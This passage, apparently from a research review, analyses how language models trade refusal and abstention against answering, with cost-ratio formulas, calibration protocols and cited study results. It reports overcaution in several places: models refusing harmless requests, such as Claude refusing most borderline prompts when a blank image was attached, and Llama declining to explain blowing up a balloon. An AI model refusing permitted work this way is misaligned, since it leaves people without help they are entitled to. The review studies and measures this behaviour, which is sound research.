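| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama and DeepSeek each do better than the other on one measure, which suggests a trade-off. But Airavata does worse than Llama on both, and changing how readily it refuses could not close both gaps. With several models like Airavata in the sample, the overall correlation could easily fail to show a trade-off that exists within each model.

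The two studies also scored responses to toxic prompts differently. OR-Bench counts any acceptance as a failure, whereas the audit counts a harmless answer as safe. A model can therefore do well in the audit without refusing much, which weakens the link between the two rates. The audit's two judges also disagreed considerably about harmful compliance, and noisy measurements pull a correlation towards zero. With only 21 models, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.40, a range that includes a modest trade-off but not one as strong as in OR-Bench.

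The audit also found that refusal habits varied less within model families than between them, and attributed this to the objectives of later training. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, over-refusal rose only from 6.62% in Llama 2 7B to 8.61% in Llama 3.1 8B. But on OR-Bench's hard set, Cui and colleagues measured a fall from 87.4% to 31.0% between the same two models. A developer may therefore change a family's refusal habits drastically on one kind of request while they stay stable on another.

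### When extra caution pays

Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured how extra caution affects both over-refusal and harm by attaching the same blank image to every request. Because the image never changed, it carried no information about what the user wanted. With it attached, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 63% of borderline but harmless prompts, up from 12%, while its harmful completions on a matching set of 100 harmful prompts fell from 18 to none.

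To find out when such a trade pays, we need to know how common harmful requests are. If their share is π, the extra caution breaks even when a harmful completion is k times as bad as a needless refusal:

**k = (1 − π)/π × (rise in over-refusal)/(fall in harmful completions)**

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. Out of 10,000 requests, the image prevents 18 harmful completions among the 100 harmful requests and adds 5,049 needless refusals among the 9,900 harmless ones. Using the image is therefore worthwhile only if a harmful completion is more than about 280 times as bad as a needless refusal (5,049 / 18). For GPT-4o mini, where the image increased over-refusal by 34 points and reduced harmful completions by 5 points, the ratio is about 670.

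The 1% is an assumption, and at 0.1% the ratio for Claude would be about 2,800. The calculation also treats every harmless request as borderline, which is far from true. Claude's refusal rate on neutral requests was 2% with or without the image. If only 5% of harmless requests are borderline and the rest are neutral, the image adds about 250 needless refusals per 10,000 requests, and the ratio drops to 14.

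The formula also weights every harmful completion equally, however severe the harm and however easily the user could find the same help elsewhere. The number of prevented completions is also small, so sampling error alone would allow a true figure between about 11% and 27%, which gives a ratio between 190 and 460. Zhang, Feng and colleagues decline to reduce their results to a single exchange rate for a similar reason: the better a model already is, the less harm remains to prevent, and the less reliable the ratio becomes.

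The figure of 280 is also an average over the whole shift. If we treat every reply that wasn't harmful as a refusal, Claude's d′ was about 2.1 before the image. The earlier formula then implies an H/R of about 75 at Claude's original threshold and about 1,800 at the new one. Someone who thought a harmful completion was 150 times as bad as a needless refusal would want Claude to be a little more cautious than it was without the image, but far less cautious than it was with the image.

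Probably no one at Anthropic chose this shift. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, changing the blank image from white to black raised refusals by 22 points, although the colour of a blank image has nothing to do with harm. A cost weight inferred from these models' refusals of text alone would poorly predict their behaviour when a user attached a photograph.

### Training on explanations

A developer would prefer to reduce over-refusal without the model answering more harmful requests, and the wording of the training examples may help. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal in a safety dataset into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains the danger. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety responses between versions.

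| Model and training responses | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful AdvBench prompts answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, statement and rationale | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rationale only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B, statement and rationale | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, rationale only | 75% | 4% | 6% |

Llama refused to explain how to blow up a balloon after training on both parts, but after training on rationales alone, it cheerfully explained how and still warned against blowing up a house. General ability changed little.

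When Kim and Kim moved the stock statement from the beginning of each response to the end, Llama answered 60% of the harmless prompts instead of 39%, although the training set contained just as many refusals. If a response opens with an apology, the model has to decide whether to refuse before it has spelled out the danger. Kim and Kim argue that stock openings teach a model to react to alarming words. Consistent with this, Llama answered 80% of the harmless prompts when the rationales named the dangerous act, and 66% when they referred only to "such a request".

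Kim and Kim conclude that refusal statements make it harder for a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A signal detection analysis of the XSTest and AdvBench figures supports this more clearly for Llama than for Mistral. Removing the statements raises d′, which measures how well a model separates the two kinds of request, from about 1.8 to 2.6 for Llama, but only from 2.3 to 2.4 for Mistral. Removing them therefore mostly makes Mistral less inclined to refuse, much as if the developer had given harm less weight.

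## Estimating a model's threshold from its own choices

A model that rarely abstains may give errors little weight or may simply be overconfident, so estimating its cost weight requires a measure of confidence taken separately from its choices. The estimate also depends on whether the threshold is measured by the model's own confidence or by its accuracy. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and answer the same questions. The first has accurate confidence and answers when that confidence is above 50%. The second is 75% confident on questions it gets right half the time, and it answers when its confidence is above 75%. Measured by its own confidence, the second model treats an error as three times as bad as a correct answer is good, but measured by its accuracy, it weighs the two equally, as the first model does.

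A ratio based on the model's own confidence describes how its choices depend on its uncertainty, while a ratio based on its accuracy gives the costs that would make those choices optimal. The second ratio therefore also reflects any overconfidence.

The two ratios can differ greatly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked models how confident they were in their answers to Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91%, but its calibration error was 84 percentage points, so most of its answers were wrong. At 91% confidence, answering was worthwhile for any error penalty up to about 10, but at the model's actual accuracy it was not worthwhile even for a penalty of 1.

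Psychologists faced the problem of estimating a threshold from choices long before language models existed. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) notes that in signal detection theory, an observer's criterion combines prior beliefs with a cost function. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) calls working out costs from decisions "inverse decision theory".

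### Measuring confidence before the choice

Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence and choices separately, in four steps:

1. The model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA, with four options each and no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option.
2. They calibrated these probabilities on another 1,000 questions. To do this, they divided the model's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) by whatever constant made confidence match accuracy most closely.
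3. They asked the original 1,000 questions again, with a fifth option for abstaining.
4. They fitted a logistic curve that predicted abstention in step 3 from confidence in step 1.

Calibration can greatly change the estimated cost ratio. The calibration constant for GPT-4o was 4.1. If an answer has only one serious rival, dividing the logits by 4.1 lowers a raw probability of 99.3% to 77%. Treating the raw probability as the chance of being right would give a cost ratio of about 140 instead of 3.3.

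The curve in step 4 has the form

**ln(odds of abstaining) = β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty**

Here difficulty is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs, with the options shuffled each time, that got the question right, so a higher value means an easier question. The coefficient β_C is negative because models abstain less as their confidence rises. At even odds the left side is 0, and solving for confidence gives

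**implicit threshold = −(β₀ + β_D × difficulty)/β_C**

**policy temperature = 1/|β_C|**

For Qwen 80B, β₀ is 3.017, β_C is −4.510, β_D is 0.041 and the average difficulty is 0.646. The threshold is therefore 3.043/4.510, or 67.5%, and the policy temperature is 0.22.

The cost ratios in the table are t/(1 − t), where t is the implicit threshold. The accuracy column follows from the numbers of right and wrong answers.

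| Model | Abstained | Right when it answered | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 69% | 77% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 77% | 74.2% | 2.9 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 71% | 67.5% | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 57% | 38.4% | 0.6 |

On this reading, GPT-4o behaved as if a wrong answer were 3.3 times as bad as a right one was good, while Gemma behaved as if errors carried little penalty. The conversion assumes calibrated confidence and no penalty for abstaining. If abstaining lost GPT-4o half a point, a threshold of 77% would correspond to an error penalty of about 5.5.

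Confidence was the best predictor of GPT-4o's abstentions. Its standardized effect was roughly ten times as large as that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text, or any feature summarizing the question's wording and topic, so GPT-4o was not just abstaining on certain topics.

### Problems with the 77%

GPT-4o got 69.1% of its answers right. If it had answered only when it was at least 77% likely to be right, at least 77% of its answers should have been right.

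A gradual boundary could account for a gap like this. Suppose a calibrated model faces four equal groups of questions, on which it is 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% confident. With a threshold of 77% and a policy temperature of 0.20, it answers 9%, 21%, 41% and 66% of the questions in these groups, respectively. About 74% of its answers are right, which is below the threshold because it sometimes answers when its confidence is low. With a sharp cutoff at 77%, it would answer only the last group and get 90% right.

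The boundary may also look more gradual than it is, because confidence can change between the two prompts. When GPT-4o had the option to abstain, it still ranked its original choice highest among the four real options on 82.0% of the questions. Suppose a model answers only when its confidence is above 75%, and that confidence can differ from the earlier measurement by up to 20 points either way, with every difference equally likely. It will answer 25% of the questions measured at 65%, half of those at 75%, and 75% of those at 85%. A logistic fit would make the model's rule look gradual even though it is sharp.

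But this mismatch can't explain the low accuracy by itself. If a model's confidence was accurate when it chose and it applied a sharp 77% threshold, it would be right on at least 77% of its answers, however badly an earlier prompt had measured that confidence. So either GPT-4o's rule really was gradual, or it was overconfident when it chose, or its threshold was lower than 77%.

The published coefficients offer some support for a lower threshold. In the simplest fit, with confidence as the only predictor, β₀ is 2.746 and β_C is −4.871, which gives a threshold of about 56% and a cost ratio of only 1.3. The fit with every predictor gives about 77% for a question of average difficulty and average Wikipedia coverage, with the wording and topic features set to zero. Kumaran and colleagues attribute their 77% to a fit with confidence and difficulty alone, but difficulty added so little to that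 fit that it seems unlikely to have raised the threshold by 21 points. For the other three models, the coefficients do reproduce the reported thresholds.

If the threshold were 56%, an accuracy of 69.1% would be unremarkable. The choice of fit affects the estimate more than the number of questions does, since the sampling error is about 5 points either way, according to a rough calculation from the published standard errors.

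### What the prompt added

The advice in step 3's cautious prompt to be safe rather than sorry may have raised GPT-4o's weight on errors, and the prompt's false warning about missing correct options may also have lowered the model's confidence in its answers.

Suppose GPT-4o took the warning to mean that 10% of the questions had no correct option. An answer that had seemed 77% likely to be right would now seem 69% likely, since 0.9 × 0.77 = 0.69. The cost ratio at the switching point would be 2.3 instead of 3.3. If it took the warning to mean 20%, the ratio would be 1.6. Because the researchers measured confidence before the model saw the warning, any such doubt raises their estimate of the model's aversion to errors.

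Other experiments confirm that a prompt can move the switching point. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes tests in which models judged whether an AI had written a text. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the models gave the same answer to nearly every text under both prompts. The models' ability to tell the texts apart, measured by d′, changed by only 0.14 on average. The paper concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern for harmful requests.

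A ratio of 3.3 is therefore at best an estimate for GPT-4o under a prompt that urged caution. A neutral prompt might have produced a much lower ratio.

### Models that hardly ever abstain

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. Its threshold would have been hard to estimate from so few abstentions. However, excluding it makes the remaining group look more cautious, and the cost weight of a model that almost never abstains would be especially useful to know.

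The multiple-choice format limits what anyone could learn about such a model. With four options, the most probable one always has a probability of at least 25%, so every threshold below 25% leads to the same behaviour, as does every cost ratio between 0 and 1/3. Open-ended questions would narrow the range, because a model's confidence in its best answer to them can be close to zero.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar difficulty in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. They asked 44 open models whether using a tool would improve a situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. They scored each question by how much the tool would help, then estimated the score at which each model said "Yes" half the time. For 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined results, the fitted curve crossed the halfway point, but the observed "Yes" rate never reached one half at any score. Dong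 and colleagues therefore rely only on the sign of each estimate and on how the models rank.

### Does confidence explain the whole decision?

Estimating a cost ratio from a threshold assumes that the confidence measure captures everything the model uses to choose. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes two tests of this assumption. First, once we know the stated probability, no other information about the case should help predict the choice. Second, choices should move consistently in one direction as the probability rises. In medical diagnosis tasks, models usually passed the second test but often failed the first, although the failures were small for the strongest models.

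Kumaran and colleagues' data fail the first test too. GPT-4o's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.55, where chance is 0.5), while its calibrated token probabilities scored 0.75. Yet adding stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models. In Gemma, internal activity just before the answer predicted abstention better than both measures combined, and the researchers don't know what the extra information is.

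Suppose a model has a token confidence of 70% on 100 questions, answers the 50 on which it also states high confidence, and abstains on the others. A fit based on token confidence alone would give a gradual boundary with a threshold near 70%, even though the model was separating the questions by its stated confidence.

A model's attitude to risk can also be mistaken for a cost weight. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) gave models a choice of contracts that could earn or lose money. Every model was risk-averse. After allowing for this, their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. A risk-averse model turns down some bets that would make money on average, so an observer who assumed it was maximizing its average score would overestimate its penalty for errors.

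### Steering confidence in Gemma

The evidence so far shows only that confidence and abstention are correlated. To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activity, a technique called activation steering. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly when it was free to abstain. On 25 of these, its best answer was far more probable than the abstention option, and on the other 25 the difference was small. They averaged the internal activity over each set and subtracted one average from the other to get a "high-confidence" direction.

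Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of 500 new questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The model gave about 30 more right answers and 29 more wrong ones per 100 questions at the high-confidence extreme than at the low-confidence one. The additional answers were therefore worth having only if the harm from a wrong answer was no greater than the benefit from a right one.

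The researchers then divided the effect between two routes. The confidence route is the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstention option's probability. The decision-rule route is a change in how likely the model is to abstain at a given probability for its best answer. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to confidence and 26.2% to the decision rule.

These figures suggest that confidence and the threshold are separate parts of the decision, and that steering acts mainly on confidence. But the confidence route includes the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the outcome that route is supposed to explain.

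Before steering, Gemma gave its best answer an average probability of 37% and the abstention option 25%. An intervention could raise the probability of abstaining to 40% without changing the four answers' probabilities relative to each other. The answers would then share 60% instead of 75%, so the best one would drop to about 30% and its lead over abstention would go from 12 points to −10. The analysis would record a 22-point fall in confidence, although only the readiness to abstain had changed and the best answer still had 49% of the probability given to the four answers.

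The steering direction has the same ambiguity, because the researchers chose the questions by the best answer's lead over abstention. The two sets also differed in confidence, with the best answer getting about 73% of the probability on real answers in the high-confidence set and about 40% in the low-confidence set. So the direction probably combines confidence with a readiness to answer, in unknown proportions.

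The experiment is good evidence that abstention depends on an internal state related to confidence. It is much weaker evidence for a separate threshold that a developer could adjust without affecting confidence. Finding such a threshold would require an intervention that changed how often the model abstained without changing the relative probabilities of the answers other than abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues also tried telling the model which threshold to use, which is a more direct way to influence the abstention rule.

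Dong and colleagues came closer to isolating a threshold. They also steered models, then trained copies to imitate the steered versions. This changed how readily the models acted but did not significantly change how well they recognized when to act. One Mistral model, for example, called a tool on 37% of requests without steering and 55% with it.

Even this doesn't identify the threshold, because lowering it from 70% to 60% has the same effect on choices as adding 10 points to every confidence level. Neither change affects how well a model separates one kind of case from another. The identification problem therefore arises inside the network too, and solving it there also requires a separate measure of confidence.

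### A protocol for models behind an interface

Outsiders can reach many commercial models only through an interface that returns text, without token probabilities or internal activity. They can still estimate a threshold:

1. Collect questions that have known answers and vary widely in difficulty. Divide them at random into a calibration set and a test set.
2. Ask each question several times in separate conversations, without offering a chance to abstain. Record the most common answer and the share of runs that gave it. In another conversation, ask how likely that answer is to be correct.
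3. Use the calibration set to find how often answers at each level of agreement or stated confidence are right. Convert the scores on the test set accordingly.
4. Ask the test questions again with permission to abstain, using several wordings.
5. Classify the replies as right, wrong or abstaining.
6. Fit a logistic curve for each wording, find the threshold t, and convert it to a cost ratio, t/(1 − t).
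7. Draw new samples of questions from both sets, with replacement, and repeat steps 3 and 6 many times. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

**Confidence.** *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes both measures in step 2. For stated confidence, it averages the numbers from the runs that gave the most common answer. Agreement is noisy when there are few runs. If a model gives the same answer 75% of the time, the share in 10 runs will typically be off by about 14 points, and in 40 runs by about 7. More runs won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, so step 3 compares agreement with accuracy.

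A model's stated confidence also depends on how one asks for it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared requests for a probability, a score out of 10 and a verbal expression, and found that larger models were more consistent across them. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) treats a stated score as one noisy observation, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats the replies to different prompts as separate measurements of one underlying belief. Both approaches support asking in several ways and combining the results.

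**Calibration.** Step 3 can correct confidence that is too high or too low overall, but it can't make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, calibration reduced the error in GPT-4o's stated confidence from about 27 points to almost zero without improving that separation. Confidence measures can also fail on particular kinds of question. Tomani and colleagues found that the spread of sampled answers worked well on trivia but was close to chance on grade-school mathematics.

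Grading errors change the estimated cost ratio. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), a program graded models' answers against reference answers, and a human check found that it marked 30% of correct answers wrong. At that rate, a model that is right 80% of the time at its threshold would appear to be right 56% of the time, and the estimated cost ratio would be 1.3 instead of 4.

The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, should stay the same throughout. Cacioli found that changing it affected how well a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, as well as how cautious the model was. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 also cut accuracy on trivia from 59.2% to 33.6%.

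**Wording.** At least one wording in step 4 should permit abstention without recommending it. An invented example shows how the results might look, with a policy temperature of 0.15 in both cases:

| Calibrated confidence | Answered, neutral wording | Answered, cautious wording |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 21% | 6% |
| 55% | 50% | 21% |
| 75% | 79% | 50% |
| 95% | 94% | 79% |

The threshold is 55% with the neutral wording and 75% with the cautious one, so the cost ratio rises from 1.2 to 3. It is better to report both thresholds than to average them, because the average would describe neither situation.

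If the model chooses from a list or answers "Yes" or "No", some wordings should also reverse what each reply means. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models both whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake. In 4 of them, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "No".

**Classifying replies.** Hedged answers and vague replies can change the estimate, so the curve is worth fitting twice, once with a strict definition of abstention and once with a broad one. When Moon gave models an explicit scoring rule, 12.7% of their replies met the strict definition and another 7.7% met only the broad one. If the two fits give very different thresholds, the range between them is more informative than either one.

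**Intervals.** The resampling in step 7 should keep all replies to a question together, because they are not independent. Each resample should also end by converting the threshold to a cost ratio. This conversion stretches the upper end of the range, so a threshold between 70% and 84% corresponds to a ratio between 2.3 and 5.3. If the curve never reaches one half within the range of measured confidence, the data support only an upper or lower limit on the threshold.

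To compare two models, one should resample the same questions for both and calculate the difference each time. *AgentAbstain* (2026) does this for two generations of DeepSeek models on tasks where an AI agent should either act or hold back. The newer generation was more inclined to act, by 0.27 on the criterion scale (95% interval 0.14 to 0.41). The two generations were nearly equal at telling the two kinds of task apart.

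This protocol doesn't carry over easily to refusals. One can ask a model how likely a request is to lead to harm, and then check in a separate conversation whether it complies. But step 3 would require knowing how often such requests led to harm, and an outsider has no record of that. Without it, an estimate of H/R relies on the model's own judgement of risk, and a model that overestimates the risk would look the same as one that gives harm a heavy weight.

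## Whether models abstain more when told that errors cost more

If a model takes the penalty for errors into account, changing the penalty stated in the prompt should change its choices predictably. Suppose a model is 30%, 60%, 80% and 95% confident on four equal groups of questions. With stated error penalties of 1, 3 and 9, the correctness thresholds are 50%, 75% and 90%, so it should answer 75%, 50% and 25% of the questions. If it declines a question at the 50% threshold, it should also decline it at the 90% threshold, because a confidence below 50% is also below 90%.

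A model can pass both checks without weighing anything, for instance by always abstaining. A flat abstention rate doesn't prove that a model ignores the penalty either. If the model is 99.5% confident in every answer, it should answer everything at any penalty up to 199, even if it is often wrong. Measuring confidence separately makes the test more informative. The test also assumes that the stated penalty doesn't change the model's confidence.

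### Penalties up to 100

Before training models with penalties, Mohamadi and colleagues tried stating the penalties in prompts. They gave 11 leading models grade-school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), questions from medical licensing exams (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). In each prompt, they stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer, allowed the model to abstain and asked it to maximize its expected score.

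The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong, and neither rate changed much with the penalty. A model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question at a penalty of 100, whereas abstaining every time would score 0. Models trained for reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, adjusted to the penalty no better than the others. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over no answer.

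Overconfidence could also explain why models barely abstain more when penalties rise. Wang and colleagues address this with RiskEval, which also asks models how confident they are. They told models about penalties of 0.1 to 100 for wrong answers on arithmetic problems, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Again, the models abstained about as often at high penalties as at low ones. Their stated confidence barely changed either, so the penalties don't seem to have affected how likely the models thought they were to be right.

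At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is more than 91% confident. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% on Humanity's Last Exam. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions matched what its stated confidence implied only 19% of the time. Overconfidence can't explain this mismatch, because the comparison uses the model's own figures. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may act on an internal estimate that differs from the one it states.

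Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. GPT-5-nano's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost 0, the score for abstaining on every question. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Telling the models to decide based on their confidence made almost no difference.

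### Experiments in which abstention rose

Kalai and colleagues found a clearer effect with open rubrics, which state in the prompt how answers will be scored. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, with thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one.

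The table compares the models' scores with and without a scoring rule in the prompt. The scores with a rule come from Kalai and colleagues, as quoted by Moon. The scores without a rule are approximate because they are derived from the rounded scores that the models earned on those prompts.

| Model | Penalty 3, rule unstated | Penalty 3, rule stated | Penalty 9, rule unstated | Penalty 9, rule stated |
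|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.1 | −0.05 | −1.8 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.8 | −0.31 | −3.5 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.9 | −0.17 | −3.7 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.20 | −2.3 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and it more than halved the losses of three of them at a penalty of 9. But all four would still have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Gemini's score of −1.50 means it got at least a sixth of the questions wrong, even though each wrong answer lost 9 points. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The scores alone can't rule out that the models had accurate confidence and answered even when it was below the stated threshold.

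Kumaran and colleagues also told models what confidence threshold to use for answering. According to Moon, large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. If the questions had four options, as in the main experiment, a blind guess would have been right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o should have answered all of them. It was too cautious here, whereas Kalai and colleagues' four models were too bold.

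Moon also describes *I-CALM* (2026), in which Zong, Li and colleagues found that models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Part of this difference follows from the scoring arithmetic. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and abstaining earns 0, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. Adding half a point to the reward for abstaining raises the threshold to 75%, while the same increase in the penalty raises it only to 60%. Moon interprets the result to mean that whether abstaining earns a reward matters more than how large the reward is.

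### Splitting the decision into steps

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested why models respond so poorly. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions from MedQA, GPQA and the broad exam set MMLU. The prompt stated the points for each outcome and let the model abstain by choosing "N", which always scored 0.

| Correct | Wrong | Correctness threshold |
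|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 89% |
| 1 | −4 | 80% |
| 4 | −1 | 20% |
| 8 | −1 | 11% |

With four options, a model should answer every question at the two lower thresholds, but on GPQA the models still abstained on some. They made a more obvious mistake when a correct answer earned 0 and an error lost 1. Answering could then never gain anything, but the models abstained on only 6 to 42% of the questions.

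Wu and colleagues then replaced the science question with a choice among four boxes. The model could pick one or decline, with the same payoffs as before. When a right choice earned nothing, the models now declined 93 to 99% of the time. They could evidently take the payoffs into account in a plain gamble, but didn't when answering a science question.

Wu and colleagues tried two ways of helping the models. With the stepwise prompt, they told the model to answer, estimate its confidence and weigh the expected values, all in one reply. With prompt chaining, they gave each task its own prompt and passed the results along. On GPQA, with 8 points lost for an error, the average score was −3.47 with an ordinary prompt that stated the payoffs, −3.43 with the stepwise prompt and −1.31 with chaining. Chaining helped a great deal, but the models still scored lower than if they had always abstained.

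Better decisions also depend on more accurate confidence. With chaining, GPT-4o scored −0.05 on GPQA when an error lost 8 points but −1.12 when it lost only 4. This could happen if the model often stated confidence between 80% and 89% on questions it tended to get wrong. It would then abstain on those questions under the larger penalty but answer them under the smaller one, which would lower its score.

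In one reply, a model with a stated confidence of 95% calculated that answering was worth 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points, and answered. In another, a model with the same confidence wrongly concluded that the potential loss of 8 points outweighed the potential gain, because it did not multiply either by its probability.

### One line of prompt and three thresholds

Moon separated the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the threshold's value. He tested four models, each at three training stages, on 500 short factual questions. These were the same 12 model versions he used in his study of preference tuning. His basic prompt used Kalai and colleagues' rule. At a threshold of 75%, he told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and explained that abstaining would score as 75% correct. A second version added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with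 'I abstain'."

At the 75% threshold, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires it to rise.

| Abstention rate | Rule only, 50% | Rule only, 90% | With added line, 50% | With added line, 90% |
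|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-4 14B | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |

A model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more. Phi-4 and three other models outside the main group had plenty of room, but none of their abstention rates rose by more than 3.4 percentage points. The result also depends little on how the grading model classified vague replies, because almost all the abstentions with the added line were explicit.

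Moon also checked individual questions at five thresholds from 50% to 99%. Without the added line, models made inconsistent decisions on an average of 13.5% of the questions, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one. For the released version of OLMo 3, the share was 40%. He always took the model's most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't explain the reversals. Small differences in the prompt may still change close decisions, and a stated threshold could itself affect a model's confidence.

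With the added line, the models made few inconsistent decisions and chose fairly well which questions to answer. They answered only 7 to 9% of the questions but got 81 to 84% of those right, compared with about 47% when they had to answer everything. They behaved much as if they had a strict threshold for answering that didn't depend on the number in the prompt.

This might follow the rule if the models estimated that nearly all their answers were less than 50% likely to be right, but Moon shows that such estimates would be too low. Using a calibrated estimate, described below, the models could have answered 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold, with 71% of those answers right.

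Other changes in wording had large effects too. Every prompt in the table asked for the same 75% cut-off, except the one marked as having no threshold.

| Prompt | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues' rule, with a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Kalai and colleagues' rule | 20% |
| Errors lose 3 points, correct answers earn 1, "I don't know" earns 0 | 24% |
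| Correct answers earn 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75, errors earn 0 | 35% |
| No threshold, only an instruction to say "I don't know" if the answer isn't known | 55% |
| Kalai and colleagues' rule, with the added line | 91% |

If the models' confidence was the same under every prompt, their implicit threshold must have ranged from excluding only the 9% of questions on which they were least sure to excluding all but the 9% on which they were surest. The added line names a way to abstain and restricts the form of the reply. The restriction alone is unlikely to explain the increase in abstention, since asking for a reply of a few words lowered it.

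### Telling the model how likely it is to be right

The models might have ignored the threshold because they had no usable probability to compare with it. Moon tested this on 50 questions by supplying the probability. The prompt gave the model its earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct (for example, 70%), and the rule. The model then had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain.

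At a stated probability of 70%, a model should answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. At 20% or 95%, it should make the same choice under both thresholds. Moon calculated how much the threshold changed the model's choices where it should have, and subtracted how much it changed them where it shouldn't have. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037.

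This measure is strict, because a model with the right thresholds but a gradual boundary between abstaining and answering can score far below 1. Moon calculates scores of 0.55, 0.22 and 0.05 for increasingly gradual boundaries. Moon therefore also estimated the stated probability at which each model answered half the time. As the rule's threshold rose from 50% to 90%, this implicit threshold rose from 55% to 68% for the released version of OLMo 3. That raised its implicit cost weight from about 1.2 to 2.1, whereas following the rule would have raised it from 1 to 9. For the released version of Tulu 3, the implicit threshold fell from 11% to 5%.

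Tulu 3's results are harder to interpret because its choices depended about as much on its own assessment of the answer as on the probability given in the prompt. OLMo 3's choices depended mostly on the given probability and still varied little with the threshold.

The average score rose to 0.18 when Moon described a quiz with no actual question or answer, and the three versions of Tulu 3 scored 0.30 to 0.51. The models in Wu and colleagues' gambling test also handled payoffs better without a real question.

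Two models outside the main group, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on the version with real questions. But when they had to judge their own answers, with the added line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstentions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. A model that can compare a supplied probability with a threshold may not do the same with its own uncertainty.

### Putting the threshold outside the model

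A developer can avoid the problem by having a program apply the threshold. Moon made each model answer every question, then asked it in a new conversation whether that answer was correct. He used questions with known answers to convert the probability the model assigned to "True" into an estimated chance that the answer was right. The program showed the answer only if this estimate was above the threshold.

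| Threshold | Answered, added line | Right when answered | Answered, external threshold | Right when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
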